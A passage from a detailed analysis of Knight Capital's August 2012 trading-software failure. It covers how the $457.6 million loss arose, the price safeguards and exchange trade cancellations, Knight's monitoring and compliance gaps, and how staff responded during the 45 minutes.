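| Program sells five lots, from $10.00 down to $9.60 | $9.60 | 0 | $510,000 | $490,000 received | −$20,000 |

The calculation shows a gain after the fifth lot because it values all 50,000 shares at $10.40, although the program paid that price for only 10,000 of them. With *n* lots of *s* shares and a price step of *d*, the paper gain is *s* × *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2, and the final loss is twice that. Both grow roughly with the square of the number of lots, so ten lots would show a paper gain of $45,000.

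The program loses money because the price falls back before it can sell. If the price had stayed at $10.40 until the selling began, the program could have sold its lots at $10.40, $10.30 and so on down to $10.00, and broken even. Short selling works the same way in reverse. The program drives the price down, shows a gain on the shares it has sold, and then buys them back for more than it sold them for.

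The SEC did not publish Knight's running profit or loss for the 45 minutes, so nobody outside the firm can say whether its books showed a gain at any point. If they did, an automatic limit on losses might have reacted late, while a limit on the size of the position would not have depended on the price.

### How Knight got out

Popper reported the day after the failure that the trades had pushed up the prices of many stocks and that Knight appeared to have lost the money when it sold the overvalued shares back at lower prices. That account covers only Knight's long positions. Knight also had to close about $3.15 billion of short positions, and its own selling had presumably pushed many of those stocks down.

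Knight could not wait for better prices. Business Standard's *Knight Capital held $7 bn of stocks due to glitch* (2012), a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal, said that capital requirements would have kept Knight from opening the next day with the position it held. It also said that Knight had held about $7 billion of stocks at one point, close to the SEC's later figure, and had cut that to about $4.6 billion by the end of the trading day.

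Goldman Sachs took over the remaining positions. According to a CNBC report summarised in The Markets Are Open's *All Eyes On Knight Capital Group Inc. (NYSE:KCG) Now After Recent Turmoil* (2012), Knight was reluctant to sell them on the open market, so its executives waited until trading ended at 4 p.m. and then looked for a single buyer. Some of the stocks were difficult to sell and Knight was in a hurry, so Goldman could bargain hard. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues also reported that Goldman had agreed to buy the shares at a discount.

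CNBC's sources said that Goldman charged Knight $440 million for the transaction, but that figure was probably Knight's total loss. The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012) quotes a statement in which Knight gave $440 million as its loss on the "entire erroneous trade position", which includes the stock it had disposed of during the day. Neither Knight nor Goldman published the discount, so the total cannot be divided exactly between the morning's trading and the exit from the positions.

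Knight's eventual trading loss of $457.6 million was 6.9% of the $6.65 billion gross position. In the example above, the price rises by 4%, and its return to $10.00 costs the program about 2%, because the average purchase took place halfway up. By the same reasoning, prices would have had to move by about 15% on average for the reversal alone to cause a 6.9% loss. The SEC identified 37 stocks that moved by more than 10%, less than a quarter of the stocks involved. This suggests that Knight lost a substantial part of the money through its own hurried selling and buying back, and through the discount to Goldman. This rough estimate could be well off, since the SEC did not say how large the position in each stock was, and a few big positions in stocks that moved sharply would change it.

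Knight built up the positions in 45 minutes, but the size of the loss depended heavily on how it closed them. INSEAD Knowledge made the same point in 2012, describing the exit as a fire sale.

### Nanex's reading of the trade data

In August 2012 Nanex used public trade data to try to work out how Knight had lost the money. Its charts showed trades in some stocks alternating rapidly between the ask and the bid, as if someone were buying at the higher price and immediately selling at the lower one. International Business Times reported Nanex's estimate that in Exelon, a utility company, each such pair of trades lost about 15 cents a share, and that about 40 pairs occurred every second. The Register's *How one bad algorithm cost traders $440m* repeated the example to explain the whole loss.

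Buying shares and immediately reselling them for 15 cents less could explain only a small part of Knight's loss. If all 397 million shares it traded had been part of such round trips, half bought and half resold, Knight would have completed about 198 million round trips and lost about $30 million, less than a tenth of the actual $457.6 million. To lose the full amount this way, Knight would have had to lose about $2.30 per share on each round trip.

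Nanex also had a theory about the software, and the blogger Durden reprinted it in full on the financial site ZeroHedge. Nanex believed that Knight had written a program to test its new market-making software by sending it patterns of buy and sell orders in the laboratory, and had then accidentally released this tester into the live market. The tester had no need to track its net position because it was not designed to handle real money. Under this theory, Knight's own market-making software executed most of the tester's orders in Exelon stock. Knight would then have been trading with itself and, as Nanex acknowledged, not losing money, so the Exelon trades do little to explain the loss.

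The SEC's findings displaced most of the theory.

| Question | Nanex, 2012 | SEC, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| What was running? | Test software released by accident | Old Power Peg code left in the router |
| What started it? | Its inclusion in the new release | Customer orders with the reused flag |
| Did it track its trades? | It kept no net position | It ignored the shares already filled |
| When did it stop? | Just before 10:00 | After about 45 minutes, or around 10:15 |

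Nanex was right that the program did not use the results of its own trades, but gave the wrong reason. The newspaper analysis by Silver-Greenberg and colleagues partly reconciles the two accounts of the end time. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange peaked at 9:58, at six times the recent average, then fell sharply and was nearly back to normal by 10:15.

The SEC did not say whether Knight bought at the ask and sold at the bid. This cannot have been the main pattern across all 154 stocks, because a program that sells whatever it has just bought does not build up a $6.65 billion position. If the average share cost $25, that position would be 266 million shares, two-thirds of all the shares Knight traded.

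The alternation that Nanex saw in Exelon could still have been real. The router was handling 212 parent orders in 154 stocks, so some stocks had more than one. If one customer wanted to buy Exelon and another to sell it, Power Peg would have run two endless loops in the stock, one buying and one selling. This is a guess, because at most 58 stocks could have had orders on both sides and the SEC did not publish the individual orders.

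### The published loss figures

Knight and the SEC published several figures for the loss, and the differences come mostly from what each one includes.

| Figure | Source and date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $440 million | Knight, 2 August 2012 | First estimate of the loss on the positions, before tax |
| $270 million | Knight's chief executive, August 2012 | Estimate of the trading loss after tax |
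| $457.6 million | Knight, 17 October 2012 | Trading losses, before tax |
| $461.1 million | Knight, 17 October 2012 | Trading losses plus $3.5 million in professional fees |
| Over $460 million | SEC, 16 October 2013 | Loss from the unwanted positions |

The after-tax figure comes from a letter to clients quoted in ABI's *Knight Says Company May Suffer More Losses from Trade Error*. The two October 2012 figures are in Knight Capital Group's (2012) third-quarter results, which do not explain why its trading losses had risen by $17.6 million since August. The SEC attributed its whole figure of "over $460 million" to the positions, but Knight's trading losses were $457.6 million, so the SEC probably either included the fees or rounded up.

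Wagner's report for the Associated Press began with a much larger figure, a quarterly loss of $764.3 million that it attributed to the software. That was the loss attributable to ordinary shareholders, and nearly half of it, $373.4 million, was an accounting entry for the favourable terms given to the investors who rescued the firm. It also included a $143 million write-down of Knight's acquired businesses and other intangible assets. Neither item was money lost in the market on 1 August. Without the trading loss, the fees and the write-down, Knight would have made a pre-tax profit of about $1 million.

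### Why price-based safeguards mostly did not act

US exchanges already had automatic safeguards against sudden price moves. After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, the exchanges introduced single-stock circuit breakers, which paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price rose or fell by 10% within five minutes. The breakers first applied to S&P 500 stocks, and in September 2010 the SEC (2010) approved their extension to the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies. *Regulatory Notice 11-37* (2011) from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, extended them to all other exchange-listed stocks from 8 August 2011. The threshold for these stocks was 30% for shares priced at $1 or more and 50% for cheaper ones.

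The circuit breakers were therefore in force on 1 August 2012, but they left large gaps. According to FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options*, they applied only from 15 minutes after the market opened. No price move could trigger a pause in the first 15 of the 45 minutes. After that, a stock could still move a long way without triggering a pause if it moved slowly enough. A stock that rises from $10.00 by 10 cents a minute is up 12% after 12 minutes, but only about 5% in any five minutes. A smaller stock could gain 25% in five minutes and stay below its threshold.

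Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012) that circuit breakers had halted trading in individual stocks and helped to limit the event's impact. Industry Working Group's *File No. 4-652; SEC Technology and Trading Roundtable* (2012), signed by exchanges and regulators, is more critical. It states that order and trade volumes had been abnormally high but prices had not "dislocate[d] significantly", so circuit breakers did not halt activity before it did serious harm. This description understates the price moves in at least 37 stocks, which moved by more than 10% that morning, but it fits the rest of the 154 better.

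Two other price-based mechanisms did not help either. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, the market-wide circuit breakers of the time required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, and Knight was selling almost as much as it was buying. A stricter system, limit up-limit down, prohibits trades outside a band around a stock's recent average price, but it was not due until February 2013, according to Mondaq's *SEC addresses extraordinary volatility in stock market*.

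Tighter thresholds would have stopped only part of the buying and selling. A circuit breaker measures the price of one stock, regardless of who is trading it. In a heavily traded stock, other investors may sell enough shares that a faulty program can buy $40 million worth with little effect on the price. The program can do this in dozens of stocks at once without triggering a circuit breaker. The working group therefore proposed that exchanges also limit each firm's total exposure.

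### Why the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks

Knight could only hope that the exchange would cancel the trades. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 in six of them, The Trade reported. The six were Wizzard Software, China Cord Blood, Reaves Utility Income Fund, E-House (China) Holdings, American Reprographics and Quicksilver Resources. The Register expected the cancellations to offset much of Knight's loss, but they did not.

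The exchange applied rules on "clearly erroneous" trades, which the SEC had approved in September 2010 along with the wider circuit breakers. Whether a trade qualified depended on how far its price was from a reference price, not on whether somebody made it by mistake. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, the price had to be at least 30% away from the reference price in events involving 20 or more securities, which matches The Register's description of the six stocks. For events in a smaller group of stocks, the threshold was 10%. Knight's trades were therefore harder to cancel because its error affected so many stocks. At 10%, many of the trades in the 37 stocks that moved most might have qualified.

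A decade earlier, Knight had mistakenly sold 1 million of its own shares and officials had voided the trades, according to a Bloomberg report quoted on the blog It's a Weird Weird Weird World (2012). This time Knight asked the SEC for relief and did not get it. Joyce objected that "by any definition this was an error" (Associated Press report in Lincoln Daily News, 2012). But Pisani (2012), in *The Knight Fiasco*, defended the exchange, noting that the rules define an erroneous trade very carefully.

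Exchanges have a good reason to disregard intention when deciding which trades to cancel. Suppose a market maker sells Knight 100 shares at $10.40 and immediately buys 100 at $10.30 to replace them. If the exchange later cancels only the first trade, the market maker is left with 100 unwanted shares that cost $10.30 each, when the price may already be back at $10.00. Traders who fear this will stop trading whenever the market looks strange, which makes price swings worse. This is why the working group wanted the rules to keep their fixed numerical thresholds.

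The cost of an error can still depend on which trades the exchanges allow to stand, so a firm cannot estimate the cost of a runaway program from its trades alone. In 2013 Goldman Sachs lost $38 million after sending mistaken orders for stock options. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports the SEC's view that the firm could have lost $500 million if the options exchanges had not cancelled or repriced many of the trades. Those exchanges had their own rules, so the case does not show that the New York Stock Exchange treated Knight unfairly.

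### The rescue and the merger

Knight's shares fell by 32% on the day of the failure and by 63% the next day, to $2.58. In its quarterly report, quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), the firm said there had been "substantial doubt" about its ability to stay in business. On 6 August it raised $400 million by selling preferred shares convertible into ordinary shares at $1.50 each. Full conversion would give the buyers about 267 million shares, or roughly 73% of the company. A-Team Insight's *Knight Under New Ownership Following ‘Algos Gone Wild’ Debacle* lists among the investors the investment firm Blackstone, the trading firm Getco and the investment bank Jefferies, which devised the deal.

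Getco merged with Knight on 1 July 2013 to form KCG Holdings. Joyce resigned as executive chairman two days later, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013).

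## What Knight's other systems recorded and why none could stop the router

At least four of Knight's systems held evidence of the fault on 1 August, but none could block an order. One began sending e-mails about the fault 89 minutes before the market opened. Once trading started, part of the order handling system identified the parent orders as filled, the 33 Account collected the unwanted positions, and the risk monitor PMON displayed them to senior staff.

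### The e-mails before the market opened

Some of the RLP orders Knight received that morning were for trading before the official opening. SMARS processed them, and at about 8:01 a.m. an internal system began sending automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of these e-mails, which Knight called BNET rejects. According to the SEC, the faulty installation caused the e-mails. These pre-market orders were separate from the 212 that led to the loss.

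The e-mails went to a group of employees, who generally did not review such messages when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* attributes this to Knight not having designed the messages as alerts. The SEC also mentioned that fact, but did not say it explained the inaction. People also overlook messages that are designed as alerts. In Kitchen Soap, Allspaw writes that engineers face conflicting demands during a deployment, because they have to watch the logs and also ignore the errors that normally appear there.

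Whether 97 messages should have stood out depends on how many rejects the group received on an ordinary morning, and nobody has published that figure. The wording of the messages was probably more unusual than their number. Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so few recipients could have seen this error before. A filter that flagged unfamiliar error messages might have caught the first one at 8:01.

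The message would still have been hard to interpret. "Power Peg disabled" suggests the function is switched off, yet it started on the missed server when the market opened. The SEC did not explain why the pre-market orders produced this error and the later ones started Power Peg. Perhaps the old code blocked the function outside normal trading hours. To see the danger, a reader had to know that RLP orders used Power Peg's old flag and suspect that a server still had the old code. *The Knight Capital Disaster* does not mention the e-mails and says the early RLP orders were going well.

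The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the loss if it had had a procedure for monitoring these e-mails. This is plausible, because 89 minutes is long enough to compare the programs on eight servers or to stop setting the flag. But if staff had misdiagnosed the problem and removed the new code from the seven updated servers, as they did later that morning, all eight would have been ready to run Power Peg at 9:30. The number of e-mails would probably have risen too, which might have revealed the mistake in time.

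Of the four systems, only this one gave a warning before Knight had any unwanted shares. After 9:30, the position grew with every minute Knight spent investigating.

### The order system and the 33 Account

The SEC did not name the part of the order handling system that identified the parent orders as filled, or say whether anyone looked at its output. A record of filled orders would not have alarmed anyone by itself, since customers' orders are supposed to be filled. It showed a fault only to someone who also knew that SMARS was still sending child orders for those parent orders.

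The 33 Account came closer to measuring the error. Once a parent order was filled, every further execution went into this account, so its balance during the failure was roughly a running total of what Power Peg had bought and sold by mistake.

But Knight also used the account to hold other types of positions temporarily, so staff could tell from a large balance that something was wrong, but not which system was responsible. The SEC found that this kept them from quickly determining the nature or source of the positions.

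Knight had set a $2 million gross position limit on the 33 Account. It had not linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure, so exceeding the limit did not stop SMARS's orders.

The unwanted position reached about $6.65 billion in 2,700 seconds, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second, after roughly 1,200 of the 4 million executions. Even at a tenth of that rate, it would have passed $2 million in about eight seconds.

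| Growth of the position | Per second | Time to reach $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | $2.46 million | 0.8 seconds |
| A tenth of the average | $246,000 | 8 seconds |
| A hundredth of the average | $24,600 | 81 seconds |
| A thousandth of the average | $2,460 | 13.5 minutes |

These times assume that the account was empty when the market opened and that the entire unwanted position went into it. If the account already held positions, it reached the limit sooner.

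The router did start trading more slowly than its average rate. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, reports that volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12% above the recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third, and peaked at six times the average at 9:58. If the extra volume is a rough guide to Knight's activity, the router was trading at about a fortieth of its peak rate in the first minute. Even at a fortieth of its average rate, it would have taken the account past its limit in about half a minute. The 12% could partly be ordinary variation, but the 116% is too large for that to be likely.

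By the time the router stopped, the position was more than 3,300 times the account's $2 million limit. The SEC did not say whether the account also exceeded that limit on ordinary days. If it often did, staff may have become used to ignoring the limit, and Knight would have needed a more realistic one before using it to stop trading automatically.

### PMON

PMON, Knight's main risk monitor, displayed positions after the trades had happened. It generated no automatic alerts about the firm's financial exposure and relied entirely on people to watch it. It did not display the limits for accounts or trading groups, so a person looking at the 33 Account had to know that its limit was $2 million. When trading volume was high, PMON was also prone to delays that made its reports inaccurate, and the SEC found that this happened on 1 August.

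The lack of alerts probably made little difference that morning, because senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account at the opening. Alerts would have mattered more if the fault had begun at a quiet time or in an account that nobody was watching.

The delays were more harmful because they made the display least reliable when staff needed to know how fast the position was growing. At the average rate of growth, a figure one minute old understated the position by about $148 million. The SEC did not say how long the delays were, but *The Knight Capital Disaster* also says that Knight's computers took a while to work out how bad the situation was.

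The firm's total position would have given a poorer warning than the 33 Account. According to Knight Capital's annual report for 2011, its long and short positions together averaged $4.06 billion at month-end that year. If its inventory was similar in August 2012, an extra $2 million would have increased the total by about 0.05%, which nobody would notice. At their average rate of growth, the unwanted positions took about 27 minutes to equal the firm's usual inventory. A $2 million limit on the 33 Account could be much more sensitive than any practical firm-wide limit because the account was not supposed to hold much.

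A net measure would have been even less useful. The same annual report estimates that a 10% fall in prices at the end of 2011 would have cost Knight $33 million, because gains on its short positions would have offset most of the losses on its long ones. By that calculation, the same fall would have cost Knight only about $35 million on the unwanted positions of 1 August, which were worth $6.65 billion. Knight had sensibly set the 33 Account's limit on the gross position, which adds long and short positions together instead of offsetting them.

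Knight Capital told investors in its annual report that senior management and an independent risk control function monitored its trades, positions, capital and profits in real time. That description fits PMON when trading was light. It covers only monitoring, and the surrounding discussion of market risk mentions no way to block orders.

Some other firms had less information than Knight. *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading*, a 2012 study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that some brokers and trading firms could not calculate their total exposure across markets. They depended on exchanges for reports of completed trades, which some exchanges sent almost immediately but others took hours to send. Knight was receiving reports of its trades and adding them up, though imperfectly.

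### Where the information stopped

| System | What it recorded | Who saw it | Could it block an order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail system (BNET rejects) | 97 "Power Peg disabled" errors between about 8:01 and 9:30 | Sent to a group of employees, who generally did not review such messages | No |
| Part of the order handling system | That the parent orders were filled | Not known | No, and it did not send the information to SMARS |
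| 33 Account | Executions beyond what the parent orders called for, mixed with other positions | Senior staff, through PMON | No, its $2 million limit had no link to SMARS |
| PMON | Positions by account, with delays and without the limits | Senior staff, from the opening | No, it worked only after trades had happened |

Knight's other systems had no means of stopping the router, which could have stopped sending orders itself but did not receive the information they recorded. Stopping it therefore depended on people reading a screen, identifying the cause and shutting down the right system.

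Even if PMON, Knight's position-monitoring system, had updated instantly and displayed every limit, the SMARS router would have sent the same orders until somebody intervened. Knight needed an automatic link from its position records to the router.

### The checks that Knight did have

Knight had several automatic checks, but none looked for what went wrong. The systems that checked orders before they reached SMARS had no reason to block the 212 parent orders, which were small and came from real customers. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, Knight built SMARS for speed and gave it few checks of its own because the trading servers were responsible for checking orders and did so accurately.

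Other firms made similar choices. The Chicago Fed researchers interviewed more than 30 people and companies, including brokers, trading firms, technology vendors and exchange staff. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems said they applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies to save time. Some brokers relied entirely on the exchanges' checks, which did not necessarily stop every erroneous order. One exchange could detect a runaway program that significantly affected prices, but not one that built up its positions slowly.

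The same interviews show that the danger was well known. Among those interviewed, two of the four clearing brokers (brokers that settle trades through a clearinghouse), two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money and every exchange had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. The sample was small, and the Chicago Fed did not present it as representative. Even so, the interviews suggest that a malfunctioning order system was a realistic enough possibility for Knight to consider in 2012.

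SMARS's own 9.5% price cap did not cover the 212 orders, and it tested only the price. A child order for 100 shares at the current market price looks normal. The fault was that SMARS kept repeating such orders, which a check that examines each order separately cannot detect.

Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but the SEC found that these did not count outstanding orders. Suppose a group with a $1 million limit holds $900,000 of stock and has unfilled buy orders for another $500,000. Its position is within the limit, but it will hold $1.4 million if all the orders are filled. This omission matters most for a fast program, which can send many orders before the first executions are counted.

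Correcting that gap would probably not have been enough on 1 August. The unwanted positions accumulated in the 33 Account, and *The Knight Capital Disaster* says Knight's systems did not allocate them to any trading strategy. If so, they did not count towards the trading groups' limits.

Knight did have one control that automatically shut down trading strategies when they exceeded their profit and loss limits. The SEC mentions in a footnote that it applied to certain strategies of one trading group, but does not name the group or the strategies. Power Peg was not a strategy of any trading group, so its losses presumably did not count towards these limits either. But Knight knew how to build such a control and had considered it worthwhile for at least part of its trading.

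### Why Knight had not linked its limits to the router

The Market Access Rule required Knight to review its controls, and Knight did so repeatedly. Compliance, business and technology staff began the first assessment before the rule took effect in July 2011, with the compliance department leading, and concluded that Knight complied. According to the SEC, they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block orders.

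An inventory of this kind can show that PMON displays positions and that the customer interface rejects certain orders, but it does not list missing controls. Daniel Hawke, who headed the SEC's Market Abuse Unit, described a different approach in the agency's press release, saying that firms must ask of each component what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

Hawke's approach does not require anyone to predict the particular fault. Even without knowing about Power Peg, the reused flag or the displaced counter, Knight's reviewers could have asked what would stop SMARS if it sent far too many orders for any reason. They would have found that stopping it depended on a person noticing the problem.

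In August 2011, Knight adopted written procedures for checking its compliance regularly, but its employees disagreed about whether some of them required evaluating the controls or only confirming that controls existed. The procedure for evaluating whether controls were reasonable covered only certain types, and left out those that would reject duplicate orders or orders exceeding a firm-wide capital limit. Either kind might have stopped Power Peg.

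The reviewers also worked from an incomplete description of Knight's systems. The September 2011 draft omitted the Electronic Trading Group, which accounted for a significant share of the firm's trading. The next draft, in January 2012, covered parts of that group but omitted the Lead Market Making desk, which Knight added only in July 2012. The SEC found that staff had to spend considerable time filling these gaps before they could evaluate any controls. The first assessment had left too little documentation for later reviewers to see what it had missed.

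Nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that senior managers knew about the problem and concealed it. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates, and all believed that Knight complied with the rule.

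These findings show what the reviewers left out, but not why leaving it out seemed reasonable to them. Allspaw notes in Kitchen Soap that electronic trading has no independent accident investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the US. Knight's reviewers may have regarded SMARS as safe because it received its orders from systems that had already checked them. That reasoning would have been reasonable for bad incoming orders, but it didn't account for errors that began inside SMARS.

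### The October 2011 loss

Knight had a chance to discover the gap ten months before the failure. One weekend in October 2011, it used test data to practise disaster recovery. When trading began on Monday morning, the Lead Market Making desk was still using the test data to generate automatic price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

The SEC did not describe the trades, but an example shows how such a mistake can lose money. Suppose a stock is trading at $10.00 and the test data puts it at $9.00. A program using the test data might offer shares at $9.01, and other traders would buy them immediately. Like Power Peg, the program would follow its code but lose Knight's money because its information was wrong.

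Knight took sensible steps to prevent a repeat. It restricted the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after it received an execution, and added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. But the SEC found that Knight did not consider more broadly whether it could prevent erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause. It also had no way to test whether its systems were using out-of-date data.

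The size of the loss may help explain Knight's narrow response. Knight Capital earned $187.1 million before tax from its continuing operations in 2011, so the $7.5 million loss was about 4% of a year's profit. That would justify fixing the system responsible, but perhaps not re-examining all the firm's trading software. Allspaw's warning about hindsight in Kitchen Soap applies to this response too. However, the SEC wrote that the same desk had further erroneous trades in the months before July 2012, so Knight had more than one incident to learn from.

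Fixing only the last fault can also introduce another. The Chicago Fed described a trading firm that had two out-of-control algorithms. After the first, the firm added pre-trade checks and the faulty code was corrected, but the correction introduced the bug that caused the second.

Knight's change to the quoting system is the most relevant of the three because it used an execution report as a signal to stop. SMARS could not have followed exactly the same rule, since a router often has to keep sending orders after a partial fill, but a working fill counter would have served the same purpose.

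## What staff and the exchange did during the 45 minutes

None of Knight's monitors could stop SMARS, so after 9:30 the outcome depended on how quickly people found the fault or cut the router off. The SEC gave few clock times between the opening and when the orders stopped, and almost all the times for that period come from the press.

### The timeline

People outside Knight noticed the trading almost at once. Eric Hunsader of Nanex said that Nanex's monitoring alarms went off on hundreds of stock symbols as soon as the market opened (Martens, 2012). Knight traded only 154 stocks by mistake, so some of the alarms probably had other causes, such as the usual rush at the opening. In *Too Fast to Fail*, Baumann (2015) describes small batches of 100 shares in nearly 150 products, many of which normally traded far less, and says that market volume more than doubled within three minutes. This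 matches the New York Times analysis by Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, though Baumann may have drawn on it.

At about 9:35, New York Stock Exchange officials called Knight to ask about unusual price swings in dozens of stocks. They had to phone several times before "deciding to shut the firm off", according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted on Slashdot. INSEAD Knowledge identifies the article as *Knight Upgrade Triggered Old Trading System, Big Losses*, by Patterson, Strasburg and Bunge. The Journal's sources were anonymous, and the SEC did not mention the calls.

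Daily Maverick (2012) reported that trading paused in five stocks: CoreLogic, China Cord Blood, Kronos Worldwide, Trinity Industries and Molycorp. If the single-stock circuit breakers caused these pauses, the pauses came no earlier than 9:45, because the breakers did not operate in the first 15 minutes of trading.

| Time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | Market opens and positions start building up in the 33 Account | SEC |
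| 9:30 | Alarms go off at Nanex | Martens |
| By 9:33 | Exchange volume is more than double its recent average | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |
| About 9:35 | The exchange makes the first of several calls to Knight | Wall Street Journal, quoted on Slashdot |
| Probably 9:45 or later | Trading pauses in five stocks | Daily Maverick; time inferred from the circuit-breaker rules |
| Unknown | Knight removes the new code from seven servers | SEC |
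| 9:58 | Exchange volume peaks at six times its recent average | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops sending the orders | SEC for the duration; *The Knight Capital Disaster* for the clock time |

The sharp fall in volume after 9:58 is hard to explain if the router ran unchecked until 10:15. The exchange may have cut Knight off at around 10:00 while SMARS went on sending orders to other markets, or Knight's staff may have been shutting down programs or servers one at a time. No source gives the time of the exchange's decision or confirms that the exchange carried it out. The early peak in volume may also be why some retellings shorten the event. Flanagan (2014), in *Lifetime Achievement*, gives 30 minutes, and Kitchen Soap gives 20.

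Gogoi (2012), in *Glitch causes big swings in some stocks*, reported that Knight told its clients at some point that day to send their orders elsewhere. *The Knight Capital Disaster* says the firm stopped trading for the day at 10:15. Knight cannot have stopped all trading then, because it reduced its position before the close, and the article itself mentions staff closing some positions by hand.

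Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, was at home recovering from a knee operation. He told Flanagan that a colleague called with the news and that his wife drove him to the office, where he lived for the next five days. He did not say in the interview whether the call came before or after the router stopped.

### The search for the faulty system

The exchange knew the orders came from Knight, and Knight's senior staff could see the positions, but neither knew which program was responsible. The Journal's sources said traders and their supervisors struggled to locate the problem in the firm's systems.

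According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, Knight called in engineers and quantitative researchers, who design trading algorithms. They first shut off new and experimental algorithms because people suspected that a researcher had written a bug. They left the RLP orders running because the RLP code had already been through its trial. The engineers later used debug logs to narrow the problem to SMARS. Orders were leaving the trading servers correctly, but the firm was filling them many times over.

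This was a sensible way to search, because an experimental program is usually a more likely cause of a fault than one that has just passed a trial. Shutting the algorithms off at least showed that they were not the cause. But the search took minutes, and the unwanted position was growing by an average of about $148 million a minute.

Comparing the servers might have been quicker. Seven of the eight were handling flagged orders correctly, so counting the child orders per parent order on each server would have exposed the faulty one. The published accounts do not cover whether Knight could have made this count from its logs. Bloomberg News reported a search through "eight sets of software", which may have been this comparison.

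### Why removing the new code made things worse

Staff then uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. They presumably reasoned that the trouble had begun on the first morning of RLP trading, so the previous version of SMARS should be safe. If the new code had been at fault, this would have been the right repair. Its actual effect followed from the flag that Knight had reused:

1. Before the removal, a flagged order that reached one of the seven servers started the RLP function, which filled the order and stopped.
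2. The removal left those servers with the old code, in which the same flag started Power Peg.
3. Knight had changed only SMARS, so the programs that sent it orders went on setting the flag.
4. The next flagged order to reach any of the seven servers therefore started a loop that did not end.
5. The loops already running on the eighth server continued, because the removal did not affect that server.

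If 80 flagged orders arrived before the removal and 80 after it, split equally among the eight servers, ten of the first 80 would start Power Peg and the rest would finish normally. All of the second 80 would start it, for a total of 90 loops. Without the removal, there would be 20.

The SEC stated that the removal "worsened the problem" but did not say by how much. If most of the 212 parent orders had reached the eighth server before the opening, the removal added only a few loops. The web article describes a much larger effect, in which the abnormal trading accelerated and spread to "seemingly every stock on the market". This is an exaggeration, because the SEC counted 154 stocks for the whole event. A removal shortly before 9:58 would fit the rise in volume up to that time, but so would a gradual arrival of flagged orders.

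The old version of SMARS would be safe again only if Knight also stopped setting the flag. The likely effects of the other options follow from the SEC's description of the fault.

| Action | Loops already running on the eighth server | New flagged orders |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the new code from the seven servers | Continue | Start Power Peg on any server |
| Stop setting the flag | Continue | None arrive, so no new loops start |
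| Stop SMARS on the eighth server and install the new code there | Probably end | Work correctly on all eight |
| Disconnect SMARS from the markets | Can no longer trade | Cannot trade through SMARS |

Disconnecting SMARS was the only one of these actions that did not require staff to understand the flag or know which server was at fault. Removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers also made the fault harder to find. All eight servers then had the same fault, so staff could no longer find the cause by comparing the faulty server with the others.

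Knight told investors in its quarterly report, quoted by Mondo Visione, that it had since removed the new software. This sounds like a repair. Investors learned only from the SEC's order, 14 months later, that removing the software during the incident had made the problem worse.

### Whether Knight had an off switch

Accounts differ on whether Knight had a kill switch. The headline of the New York Times article by Silver-Greenberg and colleagues said that the program had no "off" switch. In *How Wall Street Computers Almost Killed Knight Trading*, Klein and Zeitlin (2012) wrote more cautiously that "if there was an off switch, nobody pushed it." Albinus, a former editor-in-chief of the trade magazine Advanced Trading, relayed reports that Knight had no kill switch, but *The Knight Capital Disaster* says that somebody flipped "the kill switch" at 10:15. Bloomberg News reported that securities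 professionals were puzzled that the problem lasted 45 minutes, since a firm can typically disable a trading program instantly.

These reports conflate three explanations: that Knight had no means of disconnecting the router, that nobody had the authority or a procedure to do it, and that nobody knew which system to disconnect.

Knight almost certainly had some way to stop the orders. They did stop, and staff who could replace the software on seven servers during trading could presumably also have shut it down. The reports of a missing switch may still be right if they mean that Knight had no single control to cut off all its trading at once, so that staff had to stop programs or connections separately. The phrase "kill switch" in the web article could refer to a purpose-built control or simply to the decision to stop, so it does not settle the question.

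There is stronger evidence that Knight lacked a procedure. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide staff in a serious incident and relied mainly on its technology team to fix SMARS while it was still trading. It wrote that the team needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". The word "when" suggests that the SEC assumed Knight could disconnect the system. The SEC did not say who at Knight had the authority to order a disconnection, or whether anybody asked for one.

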